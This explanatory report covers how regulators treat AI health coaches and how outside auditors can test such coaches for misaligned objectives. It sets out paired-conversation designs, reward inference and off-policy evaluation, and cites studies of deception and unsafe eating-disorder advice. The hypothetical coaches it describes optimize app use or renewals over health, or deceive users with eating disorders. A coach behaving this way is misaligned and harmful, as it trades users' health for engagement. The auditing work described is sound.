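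Even with suitable data, the rule with the best estimated results still needs testing. A search over many rules tends to pick one whose estimated benefit is inflated by chance, so the benefit will usually be smaller when new people follow the rule. Zhao recommends stress-testing this kind of estimate, for instance under different assumptions and in subgroups, before starting a prospective study. In such a study, researchers could randomize the next group of users to the new rule or the old one and measure their health at the end.

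## What regulators make a company show

In the United States, the maker of a health coach may have to give a regulator evidence that it works before selling it, or may not have to show anything, depending mainly on what the maker claims the coach is for.

### How US law sorts a coach

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA judges that intent by how the maker designs and distributes the product as well as what the maker says, as it explained in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter to the company behind the WHOOP tracker.

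The FDA does not apply its medical device rules to two kinds of health coach. In December 2016, Congress excluded software from the legal definition of a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Other low-risk products for healthy living, such as a wristband or an app that mentions diabetes, may still legally be devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against them. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) draws the same distinction. The distinction matters because the FDA can change its enforcement policy, but only Congress can change the exclusion.

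The FDA calls both kinds general wellness products. Their makers don't have to register with the agency, submit evidence before launch, follow its manufacturing rules or report injuries to it.

### The two-part test

The FDA issued its current policy, *General Wellness*, on January 6, 2026. To qualify, a product must have only general wellness uses and present a low risk to users and other people.

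A wellness use can take two forms. The maker can promise help with something like fitness, sleep, stress or weight without mentioning any disease. It can also link a healthy habit to a chronic disease, if experts generally accept the link and the maker says only that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For example, the maker of a wellness product can claim that it "helps you reach a healthy weight" but not that it "treats obesity".

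A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place. The FDA also advises makers to check whether it already regulates products of the same type.

The 2026 version adds conditions for wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar values. Such a wearable may qualify if:

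- it doesn't pierce the skin and isn't an implant;
- its technology needs no special safety controls;
- its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease;
- its maker doesn't offer it as a substitute for a device the FDA has authorized;
- nothing it claims, does or displays prompts or guides specific medical action;
- its maker has validated any values that look like clinical ones.

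A blood pressure estimate of "128 over 82" looks like a cuff reading, so the last condition applies to it. But the maker's own testing can count as validation, and the guidance sets no limit on error. The condition doesn't seem to apply to a coach that displays only "trending up."

In one of the FDA's examples, a wrist-worn tracker that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor qualifies if its maker has validated the values. Another example is a glucose wearable that uses tiny needles and is marketed as a way to learn how one's body responds to food. Its claims are acceptable, but it does not qualify because the needles pierce the skin.

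A product loses wellness status if its maker claims it is "medical grade" or clinically accurate, offers it for screening or managing a disease, or includes treatment advice or diagnostic thresholds. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage a condition.

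### Sorting four messages

These invented messages show where the line falls:

| Message | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your fitness is rising. Run the full 28 kilometers on Sunday." | Wellness | It concerns fitness and mentions no disease |
| "Walking every day, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes." | Probably wellness | Experts accept the link, and the wording follows the formula |
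| "Your estimated blood pressure was outside its usual range this week. Seeing a health professional may be helpful." | Wellness, if it isn't part of continuing disease monitoring | It names no disease and doesn't call the reading abnormal |
| "At 148 over 94, you have hypertension. Ask your doctor about a higher dose." | Medical device | It diagnoses a disease and guides treatment |

The second message is uncertain because two passages in the guidance are hard to reconcile. One allows claims about type 2 diabetes, while the other disqualifies products whose labeling or functions include "references to specific diseases". The stricter passage follows the conditions for sensor estimates, so it probably applies only to products that display such estimates, as many coaches do. Covington also warns of ambiguities that may make the policy hard to apply.

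The FDA classifies whole products, but it considers their interfaces and functions, so a coach that regularly sent the fourth message could lose its wellness status. This is awkward for companies that make language-model coaches, because these coaches write new text for every conversation. If a user asks whether a reading of 148 over 94 is bad, an honest answer mentions high blood pressure. A company that wants to stay outside device law has a reason to train or instruct its coach to answer more vaguely, even when a clear answer would help the user more.

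The first message is the easiest to approve, even though it is the one that could injure the marathon runner with the aching knee. The test does not check whether the advice suits the person who receives it.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights gave members a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The company argued that this was wellness software. The FDA met with the company twice, then sent a warning letter on July 14, 2025, stating that WHOOP was selling an unauthorized medical device.

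The agency mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of what the maker writes alongside it. It also cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights and a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP's disclaimers didn't change the agency's view, partly because some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

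The FDA added that the feature would fail the risk test anyway, because "providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function." A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension. If that person then had a high reading at a clinic, the doctor might attribute it to nerves, and the person could be treated late or not at all.

WHOOP refused to switch the feature off (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). Some lawyers thought the FDA had gone too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called its approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

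Less than six months after the warning, the new guidance listed a wrist-worn blood pressure estimate as an example of a low-risk wellness product. On June 17, 2026, the agency closed the case. The FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) attributes the decision to WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labeling, and to the updated guidance. The letter doesn't describe the changes, and it covers only the modified feature.

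The medical danger the FDA had described remained, but in those months the agency changed its policy on when to act and WHOOP changed its product. The FDA decided only that it would not enforce device rules, so the closed case is not evidence that WHOOP's model is accurate. The model may well be good. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP trained it on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked it against clinical readings.

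### Google's trend reports

Google now sells similar features under the name Health Guardian, which report trends in blood pressure and in insulin resistance, a poor response to insulin that often precedes type 2 diabetes. *Our new health and safety tools are live* (Weaver, 2026) announced them for Pixel Watch users on September 24. The first reports were due in early October, according to *The Pixel Watch 5's blood pressure and insulin resistance trends* (Washenko, 2026).

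The blood pressure feature uses WavesFM, a model trained on billions of minutes of heart and movement data. Google's *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* reports that the company validated the feature across a diverse range of people and in a hypertension study. To judge the feature, an outsider would want to know how many people with high blood pressure get a reassuring trend and how many healthy people get a worrying one.

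Google says the trends are only for general wellness and information. Mehta's (2026) headline, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, shows how a reader may understand them anyway. A journalist's headline isn't Google's claim, and the guidance focuses on the maker's own words and design. But if many buyers share that understanding, the disclaimer affects the product's legal status more than their decisions. Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure* also predicts that people will act on the advice despite the disclaimers.

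Names also vary by country. In Japan and Mexico, Google calls the same features "vascular stress" and "metabolic stress" trends, so users there may get the same information from the same sensor under names that sound much less like diseases.

The reports also give people a reason to keep wearing the device. According to *Google brings blood pressure tracking to screenless Fitbit Air* (Rojas, 2026), users needed a paid subscription when the features reached the band in late October. They also had to have worn it for at least five consecutive days that month to get a blood pressure trend, and for at least seven days and nights to get one for insulin resistance. The wear requirement is technically reasonable because a trend needs data, but it means that a rise in wear time after the launch wouldn't show that anyone's blood pressure had improved.

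### A test of claims and hazards

Google sells its language-model coach on the same basis. *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* states that the coach is for general wellness and information. If that description is accurate, Google doesn't have to show the FDA that the coach improves health, or reveal how it chooses between versions.

Suppose two companies sell walking coaches with the same sensors and advertising. One company rewards its algorithm for steps over six months, and the other rewards its algorithm for app opens within half an hour. Both coaches pass the wellness test. The FDA acknowledges that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product "has been shown to be safe and/or effective for its intended use".

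The agency's examples of wellness software include an app that records what people eat for weight management and alerts them, their doctor or a family member to "unhealthy dietary activity". A calorie coach of this kind does not have to screen for users with eating disorders, although it might harm them. It would count as a medical device if its maker claimed it treated an eating disorder.

The policy may discourage companies from giving a coach a health objective. A product's design can be evidence of its intended use, so a coach built to lower blood pressure in people with hypertension looks like a medical device, while one built to maximize daily opens does not. The FDA has not announced this position. It is an inference from how the agency judges intended use, but a cautious lawyer would probably see the same risk.

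### Should a wellness coach have to prove itself?

Most advice to walk, sleep or eat vegetables is unlikely to hurt anyone, and anyone can publish the same advice in a book without permission. Device rules would also cost companies money and time. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) notes that going straight to market can significantly affect the cost and timing of a launch.

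A trial that tests months of coaching takes so long that the company may replace the tested version before the results arrive. If regulators required such a trial for every coaching agent, small companies might give up and the remaining products would probably cost more. That would most hurt people who can't afford a human coach.

On the other side, RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* reports on two papers in JAMA, a leading medical journal, that pointed to a possible need for more scrutiny of low-risk consumer digital health products. The FDA made a good argument for scrutiny in its letter to WHOOP, which is that false reassurance is harmful and people with high blood pressure often have no symptoms to alert them to the mistake.

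The test also assesses risk by the technology used, such as needles or radiation. But a coach can do harm through months of slightly bad advice, even if its sensor is safe. Since makers of wellness products don't have to report injuries to the FDA, such harm could be hard to notice even if it were common.

Cost is a convincing reason not to require a large trial before every launch, but a much weaker reason not to make companies disclose what they already know, such as the metric they use to choose between versions and the results of any tests of the agent's effect on health. Disclosing this would cost little, but the wellness policy doesn't require it.

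### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models, and asked for comments by October 19. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Formal rules could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

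The paper proposes to assess risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Explaining what deep sleep is would rank low on both scales, while telling a person with diabetes to skip tonight's insulin would rank high.

A personal coach naturally tends to move up the first axis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that outputs become more directive the more specific, personalized or action-oriented they are, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot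 errors.

But the axes apply only to medical devices, and Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. A coach can be highly personal and directive and still fall outside the framework because of its wellness claims.

Even for devices, the second axis concerns incorrect outputs. A coach that makes someone dependent through a long run of correct answers may never produce an incorrect one. The FDA is also considering a "competency-based assessment", modeled on how the medical profession tests and supervises doctors. That could include monitoring a system over time, which would be more likely than an exam to reveal this kind of dependence.

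The agency has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a launch in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. How well this would work for a coach depends on what the company has to monitor. Comparing users' blood pressure or injuries with those of similar people without the coach could be very informative, but error rates and complaints would leave out most of what matters.

Early reactions were mostly favorable but differed on how far the FDA should go. MedTech Dive quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who welcomed the attention to monitoring. She regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would be a change, because the current approach depends heavily on marketing.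 Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own products.

The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### A pilot that asks for outcomes

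The FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO, which comes closer to requiring evidence that a product improves health. It covers devices for patients in ACCESS, the Medicare program that pays partly for results. A selected company can offer its device to those patients without the usual authorization if it collects and reports data on how the device performs.

According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may have to supply evidence of safety, performance goals for patient outcomes, a statistical analysis plan and regular reports, perhaps every six months. The agency expects companies to use the data later to apply for authorization. Setting a goal and an analysis plan in advance makes it harder for a company to replace a disappointing health result with a good engagement figure.

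The first participant, announced on July 22, 2026, was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), Dexcom's program gives patients tailored guidance and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers therapy through an AI voice agent. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care.

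In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter sensors a generative AI feature that makes personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. Dexcom's program in the pilot also analyzes data and guides behavior, but Dexcom has to report on outcomes because it intends the program to help with screening and care.

The pilot has weaknesses as a source of evidence. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for their intended uses in the pilot. The pilot's published requirements don't mention a randomized comparison group, so a patient's improvement might have nothing to do with the device. Patients must at least be told about the device's place in the pilot when they give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

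### Consumer law and European rules

A coach that isn't covered by medical device law is still subject to other laws. None of the laws below requires every company to publish its coach's objective, but each could reveal part of it.

| Law | Applies since | What a company might have to reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive and unfair practices | 1938 | Evidence for its health claims, and internal metrics if investigated | Federal Trade Commission |
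| EU Medical Device Regulation | May 26, 2021 | Clinical evaluation of a coach with a medical purpose | Regulators and, for many devices, an outside certifier |
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | How the coach influences users, if investigated | National authorities |
| EU AI Act: notice that a system is AI | August 2, 2026 | That the user is talking to a machine | Users |
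| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk systems in medical devices | Not yet in force | What the system is designed to optimize | Authorities and certifiers |

**US consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company needs evidence for a health claim before making it, and the FTC's 2022 guidance on health products generally expects randomized trials in people. In 2016 the FTC brought a case against Aura Labs, alleging that the company falsely advertised its phone app as measuring blood pressure as accurately as a cuff.

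The law has the most force when a company has made a specific promise. A company needs evidence to claim that "users walk 30% more," but evidence could hardly contradict a slogan like "your partner in feeling great." A claim about what a coach optimizes could also be deceptive. If a company advertised a coach as "designed only around your health" while its staff chose every version by renewal rates, the records of those choices would be evidence against it. The FTC can demand such records during an investigation, though the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

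The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no deception. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This could cover a coach that harmed vulnerable users to keep them subscribed, but proving the injury would require the kind of health data that wellness companies don't have to collect.

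**European device law.** The EU rules also depend on the purpose a maker gives its product, and they exclude software for lifestyle and well-being. Their definition of a medical purpose is broad and includes predicting and monitoring disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an outside body, and every device needs a clinical evaluation. Much of that evidence is not public, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class.

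The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and the company need not have intended the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

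Few coaches are likely to meet that standard. A streak that keeps someone opening an app is manipulative in a loose sense, but an extra minute of screen time isn't significant harm. A stronger case would be a coach that deceived a user with an eating disorder about the dangers of fasting because such users renewed more often. An authority would have to show the technique, its effect on the user's decision and the harm. To do that, it would need to examine how the company trained the coach and chose between versions.

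The Act's rules for high-risk systems address the objective most directly. They require a system's documentation to state what it "is designed to optimise for", and they will cover AI medical devices that need outside certification. The rules were originally due to apply to these devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The documentation will go to authorities and certifiers, not to users, and a coach sold only for well-being won't need it.

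## Probing a coach from outside for a misaligned objective

An auditor without any of a company's documents can still talk to its coach. Most conversations reveal little about the coach's objective, because the same advice often serves several objectives. For example, a walk in good weather is good for the user, raises their step count and pleases them. To learn more, the auditor usually has to construct conversations in which different objectives call for different advice.

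### Writing down predictions first

The auditor begins by listing what the coach might be optimizing. For a subscription product, the list would include health, steps, app use, satisfaction and renewals. It could also include advertising, although Google has committed not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads.

Next, the auditor describes users for whom these objectives conflict and writes down what each objective favors. The auditor has to do this before sending the first test message, because afterwards it is easy to read almost any reply as a sign of whatever they suspected.

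| User | Health | Steps | App use | Satisfaction | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a swollen knee, is 600 steps short of a goal and wants to finish | Stop for today | Walk the 600 steps | Log the pain and check in tonight | Approve the walk | No clear prediction |
| Athlete with falling performance and a rising resting heart rate, who wants a hard session | Several easy days | Keep the volume up | Check the recovery score every morning | Approve the session | No clear prediction |
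| Very thin, afraid of gaining weight, asks for a stricter diet | Refuse the diet, ask about eating, suggest specialist help | Add walks | Log every meal | Write the diet | Write a long diet program |
| Has met the goal and wants to stay there | Maintain, with fewer check-ins | Set a higher goal | Start a new challenge | Praise and agree | Start a new program |
| Has walked daily for a year and wants to cancel | Explain how to keep the habit without the app | No clear prediction | Suggest one last challenge | Accept politely | Offer a discount or warn of lost progress |

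An auditor can base tests on the company's own promises. Google's *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here* invites users to tell the coach that a knee is bothering them and ask for a new plan. According to Google's *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit*, the coach will suggest changes to the week's plan after a bad night's sleep and a low readiness score. The auditor can check whether the coach keeps both promises, and then whether it still does when the user is close to a goal.

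Combining two situations can separate objectives that look the same in either one. Here one user is injured and wants to walk, and the other is healthy and wants to skip a walk for the fifth day running:

| What the coach optimizes | Injured, wants to walk | Healthy, wants to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Rest | Walk |
| Steps | Walk | Walk |
| Satisfaction | Walk | Skip |
| Avoiding blame for injuries | Rest | Skip |

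The last row is worth including because a company may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about getting users to walk more. A coach that always recommends rest could look caring if the first test were the only one used.

Published anecdotes rarely allow such comparisons. TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* (2026), which reported the suggestion about the dog, also quotes a user whose coach suggested leaving a toddler behind and another whose coach recommended a rest day every day. The toddler suggestion fits an objective of faster walks, but the daily rest advice contradicts it. These users differed in their data, habits and past conversations, so nobody can tell which of these differences the coach was responding to.

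### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor can load step counts into test accounts. They invent 40 people who differ in age, job and fitness. All 40 have a swollen, painful knee and have walked 9,400 steps of a 10,000-step goal by 7 p.m. Each renewed their subscription last month, feels like going out and asks the coach how to spend the evening.

The auditor sends each person's message in ten separate conversations, clearing the coach's memory each time. They then change one fact and do the same again, which gives 400 replies per version.

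| Version | Replies that advise more walking tonight | Difference from starting version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 34% | | |
| Goal is 9,000 steps, so already met | 16% | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| User would rather stay in | 31% | −3 points | −10 to +4 |
| Free trial ends tomorrow | 35% | +1 point | −6 to +8 |
| Knee is fine | 88% | +54 points | +47 to +61 |

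Lowering the goal changes neither the knee nor the number of steps already walked, so a coach that pursues health has no reason to change its advice. Yet this coach is about half as likely to recommend a walk once the goal is met. The user's mood and the end of the trial have no detectable effect, which counts against the explanation that the coach is pursuing satisfaction or subscriptions in this situation. The last row confirms that the coach takes the knee into account.

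A single pair of conversations would have shown almost nothing. If the coach advised walking 25% of the time whether or not the goal had been met, it would still, by chance, advise walking before the goal was met and not after in about 19% of pairs (0.25 × 0.75), and those pairs would look incriminating.

To tell a consistent lean from such variation, the auditor calculates the difference between the two versions for each of the 40 people. If those differences average −18 points with a standard deviation of 24, the standard error is 24/√40, or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 7.7 points either side of the average. Treating all 400 replies per version as independent would give a standard error of 3.0 points, which would overstate the precision because replies to the same person tend to be alike.

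*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models report statistical results, used 30 independent runs for each of 16 combinations of data and instructions. Repeating runs this many times is good for measuring randomness, but an auditor of a coach learns more by testing it with more invented users, since 400 replies to one user show only how the coach treats that user.

If an audit makes 25 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. The auditor should therefore repeat any striking result with 40 new people before publishing it.

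### When a bad answer is only a mistake

The coach in this audit may simply know too little about knees. To check, the auditor can ask the same question without mentioning a goal, mood or subscription, for example whether someone with a swollen, painful knee should walk further today. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this approach to separate honesty from accuracy. It first puts a model under pressure to lie, then asks about the same point three times without pressure.

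Suppose the coach correctly advises against walking in 97% of the plain conversations. Ignorance then can't explain most of the 34%. If it had advised walking in a third of the plain conversations too, the sensible conclusion would be that it gives poor advice about injuries.

A coach with a misaligned objective should answer correctly when no rival objective is at stake and less well when a worse answer would serve one. Its errors should also favor the same rival objective in other situations, such as the athlete's. Errors caused by incompetence should persist when the auditor changes the situation so that they no longer serve that objective, or should favor no objective consistently.

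Some mistakes are easy to classify. For example, when TechRadar's reviewer left his tracker off for a day, the coach called it a full recovery day, which shows only that the coach failed to recognize missing data.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure consistency by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If advice to stop, which is correct for the swollen knee, scores 0 and advice to walk scores 1, the coach's average in the starting version is 0.34. Bias² is then about 0.12, variance is 0.22 and the total error is 0.34, so about two-thirds of the error comes from inconsistency. A coach that advised walking 90% of the time would have a bias² of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09. The paper associates bias with steady pursuit of the wrong goal, but a coach that mistakes every swollen joint for ordinary soreness would also be consistently wrong, so the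 plain question is still necessary.

The same problem arises when a new version of a coach gives worse advice than the old one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that further training can make a model worse at recalling facts or resisting a misleading user, which then looks like a change in its behavioral tendencies. The paper flags a model for this problem if it scores more than five percentage points below the original on capability tests. An auditor can similarly compare both versions' scores on a set of plain health questions.

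Even if the coach clearly leans toward the step goal, it may only be respecting a goal the user chose. The auditor can test this by telling the coach in half the conversations that the app set the goal automatically. If the 18-point gap disappears in that half, the coach is probably deferring to the user. If it remains, the coach favors completed goals for their own sake.

### A real audit with signs of eating disorders

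In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a paired audit of three general language models, GLM, Gemma and Qwen. They took 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and sent each question to each model once alone and 16 times with a different short invented biography, for 1,649 messages per model. The biographies varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), and 70% also mentioned signs of an eating disorder.

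Another model, Claude, graded each reply on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping to hide symptoms. For each kind, a reply got two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, so a total of 14 points was a safety score of 100%.

Stating the eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 points. The models could evidently give safer advice but often didn't when the only signs of the disorder were in the wording of the question. This looks more like a failure to recognize danger than a tendency to favor dangerous diets.

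Replies were also about 15 points safer for low-BMI users than for high-BMI users in Gemma and GLM, and 25 points safer in Qwen. Gaps by race and gender were generally under five points. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. Being less careful with heavier people doesn't clearly serve any of the five objectives, so the BMI gap, though consistent, probably doesn't come from any of them. A consistent gap is evidence of a misaligned objective only when that objective would be expected to produce it.

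Each biography in the BMI comparison gave both a current and a target BMI, so the comparison changed more than one fact. A very thin person who wants to be thinner may be in more immediate danger, so some of the extra caution may have been right. The grading is also uncertain. A clinician who checked replies to 30 of the questions agreed with Claude's rating 74% of the time. Claude underestimated the risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%. The check covered only replies to questions without biographies, so it can't show whether a user's weight affected Claude's grading.

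In the invented audit, a grader that missed a quarter of the replies advising a walk would shrink the 18-point gap to 13.5. A grader told which version it was grading might create a gap that isn't there. The auditor can hide the version from the grader in the knee example, but this is harder for eating disorders, because whether a reply is safe depends on who receives it.

An auditor could send the coach each diet question in three versions: with no signs of an eating disorder, with indirect signs, and with a stated diagnosis. If the coach fails only when the signs are indirect, it has trouble recognizing the disorder. If it is told the diagnosis and still writes the diet for enthusiastic users but not for hesitant ones, user satisfaction is a plausible objective.

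### What company data add

Conversations show what a coach advises but not what happens to people who follow the advice. To find out, a company could give a random 5% of new users the coach without its prompts for six months, then compare their health with everyone else's. It would use measurements that don't come from the tracker, since people without prompts may wear it less.

Comparisons of product versions reveal more if the company measures both use and health. In *Bloom*, people with the language-model coach were not clearly more active than people without it, but they believed more strongly that their activity was good for them. *Bloom* also reports that the coach's relational cues, which made it feel more like a companion, increased engagement but raised concerns about attachment and overreliance. A team that looked only at beliefs and engagement would have judged the language model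 a clear success.

Past comparisons between versions of the coach can also reveal what the company favors. Suppose that in 45 of 60 comparisons, the same version did better on both app use and health. Those 45 can't show which measure mattered more to the company. In the other 15, one version had more app use and the other had better health results, and the company released the one with more app use 13 times. If it had chosen by coin toss, it would have favored app use at least 13 times out of 15 only about once in 270 tries. The auditor should still read the notes on those 13 decisions, since cost or a software fault might explain some of them. If the company never measured health, the auditor can't make this calculation, but has learned that health results weren't guiding those choices.

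### Inferring a reward from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to the coach. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes it, someone observes an agent's actions and tries to infer the reward it is optimizing. A common version assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks the option with the higher reward:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

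Suppose message A is worth two units of steps and two of app use, while message B is worth one of each. The coach has a 73% chance of choosing A whether its reward is based only on steps or only on app use, so even thousands of such choices couldn't show which reward it has.

Now suppose A is worth two units of steps and one of app use, and B the reverse. A coach optimizing steps would pick B 27% of the time, and one optimizing app use would pick it 73% of the time. Each time the coach picks B, the odds that it is optimizing app use rather than steps rise by a factor of 2.7. The auditor therefore needs choices in which the objectives conflict, as in the conversations.

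In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained copies of fairly small language models to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the training reward from pairs of outputs, one from the original model and one from its copy. Many rewards can explain the same pairs, so their method estimates a range of possible rewards and narrows it as it gets more pairs.

The inferred reward was tested by training the original model on it. With the reward from the first of five rounds of data, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive or broken-off text. Rewards from later rounds reduced its toxicity about as well as the true reward did. The method did less well on helpfulness, where the inferred reward identified the preferred output in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

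These results are encouraging, but a health coach would be much harder to analyze. The toxicity experiments used continuations of about 20 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers knew the true reward, so they could check their results against it. The method also needs outputs from the model before and after training. A company can supply both versions, but an outsider usually has access only to the finished coach.

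*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the observed system may also still be learning. A contextual bandit sends many exploratory messages in its first weeks, and an auditor who assumed the bandit rated those messages best would infer the wrong reward.

### Estimating what another rule would have done

Off-policy evaluation is simpler for single decisions than for a whole trial, because it doesn't multiply weights across decisions:

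weight = probability of the action under the new rule / probability under the rule that ran

estimated result = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

Suppose a coach has made 1,000 recorded suggestions to people who had met their goal. Each time, it chose at random, with an 80% chance of suggesting a harder goal and a 20% chance of suggesting the same goal. An auditor wants to know what would happen if the company reversed those probabilities.

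| Suggestion | Times made | Weight | Opened the app that week | Still exercising a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder goal | 800 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| Same goal | 200 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 45% | 50% |

The weights add up to 200 for the harder goal and 800 for the same goal. Under the new rule, an estimated 48% of people would still be exercising a month later, compared with 42% under the current rule. But only 48% would open the app that week, compared with 57% under the current rule. If the auditor tries many alternatives and finds several that beat the current rule on exercise but none that beat it on app use, the current rule appears to optimize app use.

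The estimate relies heavily on the 200 less common suggestions, so these 1,000 records are about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. Zhao recommends reporting this effective sample size, along with results from several estimation methods. The methods may share wrong assumptions, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

A language-model coach almost never writes exactly the same reply twice, so these weights would be useless for whole replies. Researchers have to reduce each reply to a few choices, such as whether the coach searched the web and whether it answered briefly.

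In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) piloted an LLM health coach with seven students, who uploaded data from Apple Health and rated 280 of the coach's 350 replies. For each reply, the coach could use a tool (a web search, a data calculation or an email) or none, and could write concisely or in detail. A successful tool use scored +1 and a failed one −1. The total reward combined this score with the user's rating and a small engagement score for qualities such as speed and clarity. The ratings counted for more with users who had low health literacy.

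| Rule | Total reward | Tool and engagement scores only, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 0.044 | 0.328 |
| Always use tools | 0.304 | 0.229 |

Of the four rules tested, always using tools had the highest average total, but never using them did better on the unweighted scores. The result for the total is also uncertain, because its 95% interval (0.001 to 0.524) overlaps the interval for never using tools. Zhao argues that if small changes to a reward produce a very different best rule, the results reveal a problem with the reward and don't establish which rule is best.

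One subgroup also did worse, which the average didn't show. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their ability to cope, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by about 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using them, and lowered their combined tool and engagement score by 0.315. People with high literacy and low confidence did better on both.

The pilot had seven people in four subgroups, so at least one subgroup had a single member. That is too small a sample to establish what such users need, but it illustrates why an auditor should ask for results by subgroup. The pilot's reward didn't include health. The system also hadn't recorded the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate them afterwards, and their estimates for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

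### What can mislead an auditor

**Simulated users.** In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared real people with language models playing customers in retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent's success rates with simulated users and with real users in the United States differed by 15 points on average across difficulty levels. The gap was 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 for those of Standard American English. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions, which would make them poor stand-ins for someone angrily trying to cancel.

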